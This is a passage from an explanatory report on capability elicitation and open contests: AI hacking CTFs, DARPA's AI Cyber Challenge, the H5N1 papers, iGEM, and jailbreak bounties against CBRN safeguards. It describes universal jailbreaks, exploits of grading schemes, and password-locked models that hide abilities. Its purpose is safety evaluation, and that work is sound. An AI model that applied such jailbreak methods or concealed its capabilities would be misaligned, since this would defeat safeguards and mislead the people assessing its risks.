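# Why open competitions cannot easily probe hazardous AI capabilities

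## What is capability elicitation, and why hold a competition for it?

Capability elicitation means getting an AI model to perform as well as it can on a task, through prompting, tools, added software or further training. Developers and governments need it when they judge how dangerous a model is, because they want to know what a skilled and patient user could make it do, and a few casual trials will not show that. One way to do it is an open competition, in which an organiser sets a task, offers a prize and lets anyone try to get the highest score out of a model. Organisers have already opened several hacking contests to AI systems on these lines. Such a competition is much harder to hold for biological and chemical weapons and for the more damaging kinds of cyber-attack, although underestimating a model's abilities would do the most harm in these areas.

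Small changes in elicitation can greatly affect a score. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, added one sentence to a prompt, telling the model to find and exploit a vulnerability in the program before it. This raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on a set of hacking exercises from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. A model's latent capability is what it could do if well elicited, whether or not any test has shown it. *The Elicitation Game* deliberately produced extreme cases of this in language models whose hidden ability appears only when the user supplies a password. A model's harness, or scaffold, is the software that gives it tools, memory and a procedure for working through a task. One example is Claude Code, a program in which Anthropic's Claude models can run commands and read the results.

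The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has tried to standardise elicitation. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques, including prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticise one another. It cites research in which such techniques brought gains comparable to those from five to twenty times more training compute, and it calls elicitation "part science, part craft". Because elicitation is partly craft, it is attractive to have many people try it, since nobody knows in advance who will have the right idea.

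Four more terms concern hazardous abilities. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop a deployed model from giving hazardous help, such as explaining how to grow a dangerous pathogen. A helpful-only model is a version without refusal training. AI laboratories use it internally to measure capability, because it attempts to answer hazardous questions and evaluators can then mark its answers. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. If 10 in 100 novices complete a laboratory procedure unaided and 25 in 100 complete it with a model's help, the uplift is 15 percentage points. An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. Elicitation can create one, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system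 could be sensitive to share.

### Why one team's low score is weak evidence

Solving a task shows that a model has the ability to do so, provided the answers had not leaked into its training data. Failure is harder to interpret, because the score is the same whether the model lacks the ability or the testers failed to bring it out. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, cite two low scores that later testers overturned.

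The first came from CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests that Meta released in 2024. Its buffer-overflow exercises require the model to find an input that exploits a memory error in a short program. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 5%, and Meta's researchers concluded that language models were unlikely to disrupt cyber-attack or defence yet. Glazunov and Brand noticed that the test gave the model a whole source file and required it to answer without any reasoning. They gave the same model a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and an automatic check on each solution. It then scored 71% with one attempt and 100% with ten. The extra attempts explain little of the gain, since twenty attempts in Meta's original format reached only 20%. On a second category of exercises the top score rose from 24% to 76%, but some of those programs contained an easy solution that Meta had not intended,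 and the best score was 58% after it was removed.

The second case is InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 exercises from a practice site for high-school students. In a CTF ("capture the flag") contest, players break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string of text, the flag. The set's makers reported in 2023 that GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 exercises. Google DeepMind later reported 24 of 81 for Gemini 1.0, and another group reached 72 of 100 with an elaborate harness. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) then reported 95% with simple, well-known methods, or 92% using GPT-4o alone, after about five weeks of work.

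That jump from 40% to 92% somewhat overstates the new harness's advantage. Turtayev and colleagues dropped 15 exercises, most of which needed web pages that no longer worked, and allowed five attempts at each of the rest. Their own baseline gives a fairer comparison. On the same 85 exercises, GPT-4o solved 26 with one attempt and 43 with ten in the old harness, and 79 with five in the new one. They also suspected that parts of the set had leaked into the training data, because an agent that was stuck sometimes produced the flag for a different exercise. But leaked answers would also have helped GPT-4o in the old harness, so they can hardly explain a gain this large.

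Better models have not solved the problem. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measured the length of cyber task, in skilled human time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. The estimate rose from about 2 hours to about 14 when the agent's budget was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). If the score is still rising when the test stops, AISI treats it as a lower bound. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security company Irregular, found that about 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, at an average cost of around $10 a run. The effect varies by field. On a set of medical questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

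### The two contests of March 2025

One small team did both of the re-tests that Petrov and Volkov cite. The results show that re-testing is useful, but not that opening it to many teams is. To test this, Petrov and Volkov's organisation, Palisade Research, opened two hacking contests to AI teams.

Palisade held the first, AI vs. Humans, over 48 hours in mid-March with Hack The Box, a company that runs a training and contest platform for hackers. The contest offered $7,500 in prizes and had 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled form). The organisers chose these fields because an agent could do all the work on its own machine, and they aimed for a difficulty at which their older agent from the InterCode work would solve about half the challenges. Of 403 registered teams, 158 solved at least one challenge. Four of the seven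 AI agents solved 19, one solved 18 and two solved 14. The best agent came 20th. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) instead reports eight agents, five of which solved 19.

A week later, Hack The Box added an AI track to its annual Cyber Apocalypse event, for which 8,129 human teams had registered. Two AI teams entered four agents. The best, CAI, from the Spanish company Alias Robotics, solved 20 of 62 challenges and finished 859th. Palisade's three agents solved five, three and two. CAI's score understates its ability. Its makers, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), report in *Cybersecurity AI* that they ran it for only three hours of the event and that it ranked 22nd when they stopped.

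These results are now out of date. By November 2025, GPT-5 had finished 25th in one of the year's hardest contests, ahead of 93% of the human field (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025, *GPT-5 at CTFs*), and Anthropic enters Claude in hacking competitions as a regular stress test. But the conclusion that Petrov and Volkov drew from the 2025 contests still matters. They claimed that an open market in elicitation can complement in-house testing at low cost.

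### Did the crowd make the difference?

AI vs. Humans supports that claim less than its scoreboard suggests. CAI's developers had put about 500 hours into their harness, a lone entrant under the name Imperturbable spent 17 hours, and staff at Palisade, the organiser, gave off-the-shelf Claude Code a prompt for this kind of contest. All three agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges. No agent solved the twentieth, so any advantage from CAI's 500 hours could show only in speed. Palisade's staff had solved 14 with their previous best agent, and they made up the five-challenge difference using a commercial product, without outside help.

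Turnout was also low. Palisade invited nine start-ups that build offensive AI tools, expecting them to want the publicity, but none accepted and most did not reply. One of three invited research groups and one of two invited frontier laboratories took part. CAI and a few individuals joined without being invited. The final table lists five agents from outside Palisade.

Cyber Apocalypse is better evidence for involving outsiders. Palisade's Claude Code agent solved only five challenges to CAI's 20, largely because its harness could not interact with external machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. Anyone relying on Palisade's agents alone would have estimated AI ability at a quarter of what CAI showed. But one more team was enough to reveal this, and the organisers could identify the fault themselves.

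Neither contest shows whether an entrant did well because of its harness or its model, because the entrants ran different models. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in four harnesses on 17 new challenges, and it solved 12, 11, 7 and 3. Testing the model only in the worst harness would have understated its best score by three-quarters, which is a good reason to try several. However, the model solved 11 in Claude Code, one fewer than in the best harness, a proprietary security agent, while the two low scores came from research harnesses designed specifically for capture-the-flag tasks. With a much weaker model, Claude Haiku 3.5, no harness solved more than three.

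A real crowd did assemble in November 2025, for Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, 120 AI teams, with people supervising the agents, attempted at least one of 36 challenges, and three challenges defeated all of them. The field as a whole therefore solved 33. The best single AI team solved 32, as Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reported, so the other 119 added one challenge between them. (A human team solved all 36.)

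That comparison is a little unfair to the crowd, because nobody could have named the best team in advance, and a contest is one way to find it. Still, a tester who made a sensible guess would have come close to the best result. In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca (2025) describes coming fifth as an individual by doing little more than starting Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex and telling them to continue when they stopped early. 0ca captured 38 of the 45 flags, and CAI won with 41.

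A single evaluator can get some of the same benefit more cheaply. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports the success rate of whichever harness did best, which amounts to a small contest inside one company. Evaluators can also close part of the shortfall just by spending more. On two simulated networks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator.

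### What many teams add

The theoretical case for using many teams is stronger than the record so far. Suppose some method brings out an ability that a model's ordinary scores do not show, and each team has an independent 20% chance of finding the method. All *n* teams miss it with probability 0.8ⁿ, so at least one finds it with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 20% for one team, 67% for five and 99% for twenty.

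That result depends mostly on the teams being independent, but teams read the same papers, start from the same few models and copy the harness that won last time. Suppose there is an even chance that the whole field shares an assumption that rules the method out, and that each team otherwise has an independent 40% chance of finding it. A single team's chance is still 20%, but the chance that at least one of n teams finds the method is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.6ⁿ), which can never exceed one half.

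| Teams | Chance that at least one succeeds, if independent | The same, with a possible shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% |
| 20 | 99% | 50% |

The same figures show how much a failure should count. Suppose someone starts out believing there is a 50% chance that a working method exists. If one team looks and finds nothing, that estimate should fall only to 44%, so one team's low score is weak evidence. If twenty independent teams find nothing, it should fall to about 1%. But if the twenty may share a blind spot, it should fall only to 33%, and failures by another hundred similar teams would not lower it further.

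In AI vs. Humans, every agent that solved 19 challenges missed the same one, which 19 human teams solved. This hints that such blind spots are real, but the challenge may just have been hard, since most human teams failed it too. Hack The Box could only guess why the agents missed it. Either way, an organiser should care more about the diversity of entrants than their number.

### What an open contest needs

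Palisade could hold its contests because five conditions held, the fourth of them only just.

1. Access to the model. Entrants must be able to run the model whose ability is in question, in a form that will attempt the task. In 2025 anyone with a credit card could get models good enough to compete.
2. A task that someone can score. A flag is a string of characters, and a computer can check it at once without any expert's opinion.
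3. A safe place to run. The challenges consisted of files and machines that Hack The Box had prepared, so a successful attack harmed nobody.
4. Entrants. The contest has to draw people with the skill to improve on the organiser's own attempt and with different ideas about how to do it, and $7,500 drew few.
5. Freedom to publish. Palisade released its event data and described several of the agents, and 0ca posted the records of every attempt at NeuroGrid; if winners had to keep their methods secret, other testers would go on getting the old low scores.

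## Why does hacking have open offensive contests when biology has none?

Palisade could build its contests on existing customs, because hackers have competed in public for decades and have settled habits for handling dangerous discoveries. Biologists also hold large open competitions, but none in which entrants try to make a pathogen more dangerous. The difference is partly cultural, but most of it comes from four facts about software. Developers can often fix a flaw within days, testers can attack a copy without hurting anyone, a machine can confirm that an attack worked, and the people most likely to misuse a method usually know it already.

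### Contests, bounties and disclosure

Most capture-the-flag contests, like the two that Palisade opened to AI teams, consist of a list of prepared challenges. In another format, each team defends its own server while attacking everyone else's. Players usually publish their solutions afterwards, and beginners learn hacking from them.

A bug bounty applies the same skills to real products. A company invites outsiders to look for flaws in its systems and pays for the ones it can confirm. Hunters need the invitation because breaking into a system without permission is generally a crime. Zhang, Ji and colleagues built BountyBench, a test for AI agents, from 40 past bounties with awards of between $10 and $30,485. They write that the hunter usually submits a report of the flaw with steps to reproduce it, and the company's experts then correspond with the hunter to assess it.

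In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, the two prepare a fix with anyone else whose products are affected, and the public gets the details once the fix is out. Many finders set a deadline, often 90 days, after which they publish whether or not the maker has acted. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, compares this procedure with the customs of biology and nuclear research.

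BountyBench shows how well software suits this kind of testing. It copies 25 real systems into containers, isolated environments on a computer where an agent can delete another user's project without affecting any real customer. A program checks that each attack works on the vulnerable version and fails on the repaired one. Preparation took a lot of work because the team had to reproduce every flaw by hand and write some of the patches. They then released the benchmark, arguing among other things that it added little to the risk from similar work already in circulation.

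### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The US government has paid for a much larger contest of this kind. In 2023 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, launched the AI Cyber Challenge. ITPro's *‘AI Cyber Challenge’ shows US gov is already acting* put the prizes at up to $20 million. Teams had to build programs that find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm that came second, explains that the contest was open to the public.

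*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the final using the organisers' full records. Seven of 42 entrants reached it, and their systems ran for about 143 hours in August 2025, each with $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The organisers planted flaws in copies of real programs, modelling most of them on past flaws. A system proved that a flaw existed by submitting an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave. Each proof earned one or two points, and a working patch earned three to six.

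DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 11 of them. According to CyberScoop, all 11 were in Java programs, and the systems patched none of the six unplanted flaws in C. The 18 flaws went to the software's maintainers through responsible disclosure, and the maintainers had independently found and patched one of them.

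Every finalist also had to release its system as open-source software. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, links this rule to the contest's emphasis on practical use. Four teams released their systems on the day DARPA announced the results. Attackers could use these systems too, since they produce inputs that break programs, but DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, presented the release as a way to get tools to defenders immediately. The scoring favoured repair, so the challenge was only partly an offensive contest. DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge (2014–2016) was more offensive, because its entrants' programs exploited flaws as well as patching them. They did this on an operating system reserved for the event.

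The scores are a poor measure of what each system could do. Zhang, Park and colleagues concluded that stability explained most of the gap between teams. The winner scored 392.8 points and the runner-up 219.4, but the second- and third-placed systems both stalled around the time of a challenge that needed about a terabyte of disk space and had probably crashed them. Automatic checking also had limits. One flaw caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that tried their input once discarded a valid proof. When the researchers later judged whether patches fixed the flaws, they still relied on at least two human experts.

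### The H5N1 papers

Biologists had their own argument about openness in 2011 and 2012, over a bird flu virus called H5N1. More than half of the few people known to have caught it had died, but it did not spread from person to person. Two teams each altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin submitted its to *Nature*.

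US officials asked for the opinion of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on research that could be misused. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) points out that the board had no legal power over publication. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that in December 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. It wanted the journals to report the main findings without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The following month, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to pause such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

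In March 2012, after receiving revised manuscripts, new data and a classified briefing, the board reversed its position. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's later that year.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. These members no longer thought the papers would enable misuse in the near term. They thought knowing the mutations might help health agencies watch for dangerous strains and choose which vaccines to stockpile. They also feared that if the United States held back useful information, countries where the virus was circulating would be less willing to cooperate.

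Full publication also won partly because the board found no workable option between publishing and withholding the details. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* recounts that the original plan was to give the full details to certain authorised researchers. But Ken Berns, a member of the board, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for getting the details to those who needed them, and that "no agency was willing to take it on". Hackers already had such a mechanism in coordinated disclosure.

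### Biology on the same four points

The H5N1 case shows that biology lacks much of software's advantage. If someone had released such a virus, the main remedy would have been a vaccine, which takes months to develop and longer to manufacture and distribute. The six dissenters also doubted that the warning was of much immediate use, because surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible flu before it had spread.

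There was also no harmless copy to attack. A ferret experiment needs live virus, and if it succeeds, the laboratory holds a more dangerous virus than it started with. Safety then depends on containment, which sometimes fails. Epstein recounts that in 2014 leading US government laboratories reported shipping live anthrax samples that they should have inactivated, discovering forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminating a mild flu culture with H5N1.

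Even deciding whether an experiment had succeeded was difficult, whereas in a hacking contest a short program checks in seconds whether an attack worked. All 18 voting members had Fouchier's manuscript and could question him about it. The majority concluded that his mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to pass between ferrets through the air, but the minority concluded that they did.

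The evidence on what attackers already knew was mixed. The board noted that both teams had used well-known techniques, and *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* includes Fouchier's argument that terrorists had much easier options. But before these experiments, nobody had known whether H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals. News that it could was an attention hazard, a risk that comes from drawing notice to a dangerous possibility even without details, so redacting the methods would not have removed it.

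The United States Government's (2026) policy of 20 July ends federal funding for research that makes a pathogen more transmissible or changes which hosts it can infect, among other effects, when the result could seriously harm society. The policy generally still permits purely computational research. A contest held entirely on computers might therefore comply, but no laboratory could use federal money to make a winning design that met the policy's definition and test whether it worked.

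### iGEM's safety rules

Biology does have a successful open contest, the International Genetically Engineered Machine competition (iGEM), in which teams made up mostly of students engineer organisms to do something useful. It grew from five teams in 2004 to 397 in 2023, according to Bao's *Engaging Scientists in Biorisk Management*. The 2025 event in Paris had more than 400, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *The International Genetically Engineered Machines (iGEM)* (2026).

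iGEM stays open by keeping hazardous work out. iGEM's *Safety Rules* (2020) prohibited work with organisms in Risk Groups 3 and 4, the two most dangerous classes of microbe, and work in the high-containment laboratories where scientists normally handle them. That year the organisers also banned the virus that causes COVID-19. Teams may not release their creations outside the laboratory or test them on people, including themselves. A White List names common organisms and parts that need only ordinary oversight, while projects involving animals or some kinds of antimicrobial resistance receive closer scrutiny. A team that breaks the rules can face immediate disqualification.

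iGEM medals also depend partly on responsible conduct, a rule that anyone designing a contest around hazardous abilities could copy. But nobody can learn from iGEM what a skilled team could do with a dangerous pathogen, because its rules forbid teams from trying.

### Where chemistry falls

Chemical weapons fall between hacking and biology, but closer to biology. Nobody can patch a poison as they would a software flaw, and fully testing whether someone has made one requires the substance itself and a laboratory to analyse it. An open chemical contest, like a biological one, therefore could not let entrants finish the task. Chemistry is more like hacking in how much attackers already know, since several governments developed and used chemical weapons during the twentieth century and much of the general history is public.

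The worst case is also smaller in chemistry than in biology, because a chemical does not reproduce or spread from person to person. This may be why national security experts were more worried about pandemic biology than about chemical attacks in a survey described in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). A leaked chemical method would probably lead to fewer deaths than a leaked biological one, but publishing a fix would not undo either leak.

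### How far the contrast holds

Software's advantage in repair is easy to exaggerate. A patch protects only the people who install it, and some hospital and industrial equipment runs for years without one. DARPA (2025) described the open-source software beneath hospitals, power plants and water systems as "pervasively vulnerable", and Winchell called the usual way of finding and patching flaws slow and expensive. A working attack on a control system that its owner will not replace for ten years is more like a published pathogen method than a flag captured in a contest. AI companies already restrict access to their strongest cyber models. The case for open hacking contests therefore applies to contests on prepared targets, not to every kind of cyber-attack.

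Some biological defences, on the other hand, can be tested and updated like software. Companies that make DNA to order often check whether the customer is legitimate and whether the sequence belongs to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Software does much of this screening. A tester can attack a copy of the program, another program can report whether an order got through, and the developer can issue an update, as happened after a study by Microsoft researchers. But such a test shows only whether a sequence passes the screen, and finding out whether the sequence would still do harm requires laboratory work. An update also helps only where companies adopt it, and Wasil and colleagues note that the US government's 2010 screening guidance was voluntary. Scientists can update vaccines too, which is why the NSABB majority saw value in learning about mutations early, but this takes far longer than updating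 a program.

Critics of secrecy argue that it leaves biological defences untested. Fouchier said that highly respected virologists had believed until a few years earlier that H5N1 could never spread through the air between mammals, and his experiment suggested that they were wrong. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) also warn that the new US policy's limits on carefully regulated research could weaken preparation for future outbreaks. This argument has some force, because software makers have often ignored a flaw until someone threatened to publish it.

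The critics are right that somebody has to test the defences, but the testing need not be open to everyone, nor the results public. In 2012, scientists who had discovered a new strain of a highly lethal nerve toxin left its genetic sequence out of their first publication and shared it with colleagues who could work on an antitoxin. Wasil and colleagues cite this as responsible practice, and it closely resembles coordinated disclosure. They also point out that a decision to release information, unlike a decision to withhold it, cannot be reversed. This matters less in software, where a fix can make the released information nearly worthless.

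Openness also does more harm in biology because an experiment can create the threat. A bug hunter finds a flaw that is already in the product, and someone else may well find it too, as the maintainers did during the AI Cyber Challenge. An experiment that enhances a virus may produce something that would otherwise never have existed. In 2013 the US health department decided to fund such work on H5N1 only if natural evolution could produce the same virus, a rule Epstein calls the "No Blue Sky" principle. He argues that if a virus is very unlikely to arise naturally, studying it brings little benefit, and an accident or theft in the research programme becomes the most likely way it would be released.

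An open contest is therefore easiest to justify when the target is software that its owner can repair. The safeguards on an AI model fit that description even when they restrict access to biological knowledge, and AI companies have offered outsiders money to break them.

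## Do bounties for breaking CBRN safeguards show what a model can do?

Anthropic and OpenAI both pay outsiders who find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of questions. In these bounties, the questions concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The bounties are useful tests of safeguards, but they show much less about the model's hazardous abilities, and a bounty that nobody wins shows almost nothing about them.

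### Anthropic's first two tests

Anthropic's safeguard, Constitutional Classifiers, is a set of programs that read a user's messages and the model's replies and block hazardous content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first test, in which a prototype guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic ran the test with HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties, and they invited 405 of 800 applicants to try to get answers to ten CBRN questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the entrant got answered. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a helpful-only model typically gave.

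About 183 people actively participated over two months. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account of the work, reports that they spent more than 3,000 hours, near the low end of the researchers' range of 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report answered more than five. Anthropic still paid $95,000 because it rewarded partial success. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced it to a mistake in how they had deployed the system. However, the prototype was too strict for ordinary use because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat site.

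From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to make a demonstration version answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did so on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. It classed another as borderline, partly because that entrant had supplied some of the last answer. The other two used several jailbreaks each, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

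### From open to vetted entry

HackAPrompt 2.0, a public jailbreaking contest sponsored by OpenAI, was also open to everyone. In *NEW*, Yanni announced a $50,000 track on CBRNE topics (the E stands for explosives) and told readers they needed no technical experience to win. Learn Prompting's *4 New CBRNE Challenges + a $65,000 Prize Pool* then announced a larger prize pool, an extension to 19 June 2025 and three challenges that required a universal jailbreak. In a bonus round with 18 targets, a success counted for less as more people achieved it, which gave entrants a reason to attempt what others could not do.

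Anthropic and OpenAI have since asked people to apply to join their bounties. In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered selected researchers up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased version of its classifiers, which guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It said it was limiting entry so it could give timely feedback. On 22 May it moved the participants to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes a standing programme that pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. The questions now concern only biological threats, and more detailed and accurate answers earn more. Accepted entrants get free access to a model with the same safeguards as Anthropic's most advanced one.

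OpenAI began its bounties in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person who got answers to ten biological and chemical questions with a single prompt, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. Its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept those prizes, and its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the challenge to five biology questions. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a standing private programme and doubled the main prize to $50,000. From 28 July it covered only GPT-5.6. Entrants in every round had to pass an application check and sign a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's announcements give the rules and prizes but no results.

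| Bounty | Date | Entry | Questions | Top prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, prototype | Results February 2025 | By invitation | 10 on CBRN | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, demo | February 2025 | Open | 8 on chemical weapons | $20,000 |
| HackAPrompt 2.0, CBRNE track | To June 2025 | Open | Several challenges | Share of $65,000 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | May 2025 | By invitation | CBRN topics | $25,000 |
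| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | By invitation | 10 on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | September 2025 | By invitation | 10 on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| Anthropic, standing programme | March 2026 version | By invitation | A confidential set on biology | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | By invitation | 5 on biology | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| OpenAI, standing programme | From July 2026 | By invitation | A set challenge on biology | $50,000 |

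Open entry was a brief exception in the first half of 2025. Before that, Anthropic had screened the entrants for its prototype.

### What each result implies

An attempt to break a model's safeguards can have four outcomes, depending on whether the safeguards fail and whether the model's answer is accurate. Each outcome implies something different about the model's underlying capability.

| | The answer is accurate | The answer is wrong, vague or missing |
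|---|---|---|
| The safeguard breaks | The model can give at least this answer, which sets a lower bound on its ability. | Unclear. The model may lack the knowledge, or the jailbreak may have made its answer worse. |
| The safeguard holds | The model can give the permitted information in its reply. The result shows nothing about what the safeguard withheld. | Nothing. A capable model and an incapable one would both produce this result. |

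A break with an accurate answer is the only strong evidence in the table, but someone still has to confirm that the answer is accurate and came from the model. If an entrant supplies part of the answer, as one did in Anthropic's demo, that part isn't evidence of what the model can do. In both of Anthropic's early tests, an automated grader compared each answer with an unguarded model's answer, so a pass showed that the two models agreed, but they could both have been wrong.

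The comparison also meant that Anthropic could learn little about capability from the winners. It already had a helpful-only model and could ask it the ten questions directly. Outsiders had no such model. They could learn from a win that the guarded model would produce detailed answers, but not how good those answers were.

An accurate answer can also come from a system whose safeguard has held. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful prototype reports mostly exploited the marking scheme without really getting past the classifiers. They believed many of the high-scoring answers were much less useful than the unguarded model's. Anyone who counted those answers as breaks would have overestimated both the safeguard's weakness and the hazardous knowledge it let through.

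When the safeguard holds and the model refuses, the result doesn't show what the model can do. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several versions of one OpenAI model, including a version without biological safeguards. It found the model highly capable across its biology benchmarks. On one task about evading screening, every version with full production safeguards refused, while an early version without the outer filters rarely did. A bounty hunter with access only to a production version would have seen the refusals and learned nothing about what the model could do without those safeguards.

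An unclaimed prize is nearly as uninformative, and it reveals less about the model the stronger the safeguard is. Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that a model could answer a bounty's questions, and that entrants have a 5% chance of getting past the safeguard either way. The prize then goes unclaimed 95% of the time if the model could answer, and always if it could not. If nobody claims it, the estimate should fall from 50% to 0.475/0.975, or about 49%. If entrants had only a 1% chance of getting past the safeguard, the estimate would fall to 49.7%. In the earlier example without a safeguard, a single team's failure lowered the same estimate to 44%.

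### The jailbreak tax

A wrong answer from a jailbroken model is hard to interpret because the jailbreak can itself damage the answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure the damage without asking anything hazardous. They took mathematics problems and multiple-choice biology questions with known answers and made models refuse them, for example by instructing or training them to do so. They then applied eight known jailbreaks and compared the answers with those of the original model. The jailbreak tax is the share of accuracy lost, counting only the questions that the jailbroken model answered:

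jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ original accuracy

For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The most damaging jailbreak cut that accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. Anyone who saw only the jailbroken answers would have concluded that the model could hardly do school mathematics.

Other jailbreaks in the same study barely reduced the model's accuracy, and how well a jailbreak got past refusals did not predict how much accuracy would fall. Bounties mainly reward entrants for getting past the safeguard, so the winning method may not bring out the model's best answers.

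Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced accuracy about as much in larger models as in smaller ones. Later evidence from stronger models suggests that more capable models lose less. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of harmless science questions, mostly on biology. They tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, much as a determined attacker would. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, with its thinking effort set to maximum, lost 7.7%. The two papers may disagree because they used largely different jailbreaks and because even the largest Llama 3.1 model is much weaker than Opus 4.6.

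How much performance a model loses when jailbroken still varies widely by jailbreak and task. Anthropic had earlier found that some jailbreaks reduced a model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 74% to as low as 32%. Zhu and colleagues found a larger average loss on GPQA Diamond (21.8%) than on a set of biology questions that mostly tested recall (12.0%). In a preliminary test on an agentic task, in which a model works through many steps, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 lost an average of 40%. But Opus 4.6 lost only 2% under the strongest attack they tried, which was automated.

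If someone jailbreaks a leading model and asks short factual questions, the answers may be almost as good as an unguarded model's, in which case the lower bound is fairly close to the model's real ability. On long tasks, the lower bound could be far too low. These findings come from one developer's models and from harmless questions, and Zhu and colleagues had to assume that the loss in performance would be similar on hazardous ones. They advise developers who argue that a model is safe to release not to count on jailbreaks making it much less capable.

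Prize rules can lower the bound further. In the prototype test, entrants earned the reward once an answer had half the detail of one from an unguarded model, so they had little reason to improve it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that stronger incentives might have produced more powerful attacks. HackAPrompt paid $500 to whoever held the record for the shortest successful prompt on a challenge, regardless of the answer's quality. Anthropic's current sliding scale gives entrants more reason to seek a good answer.

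### A few questions and a whole project

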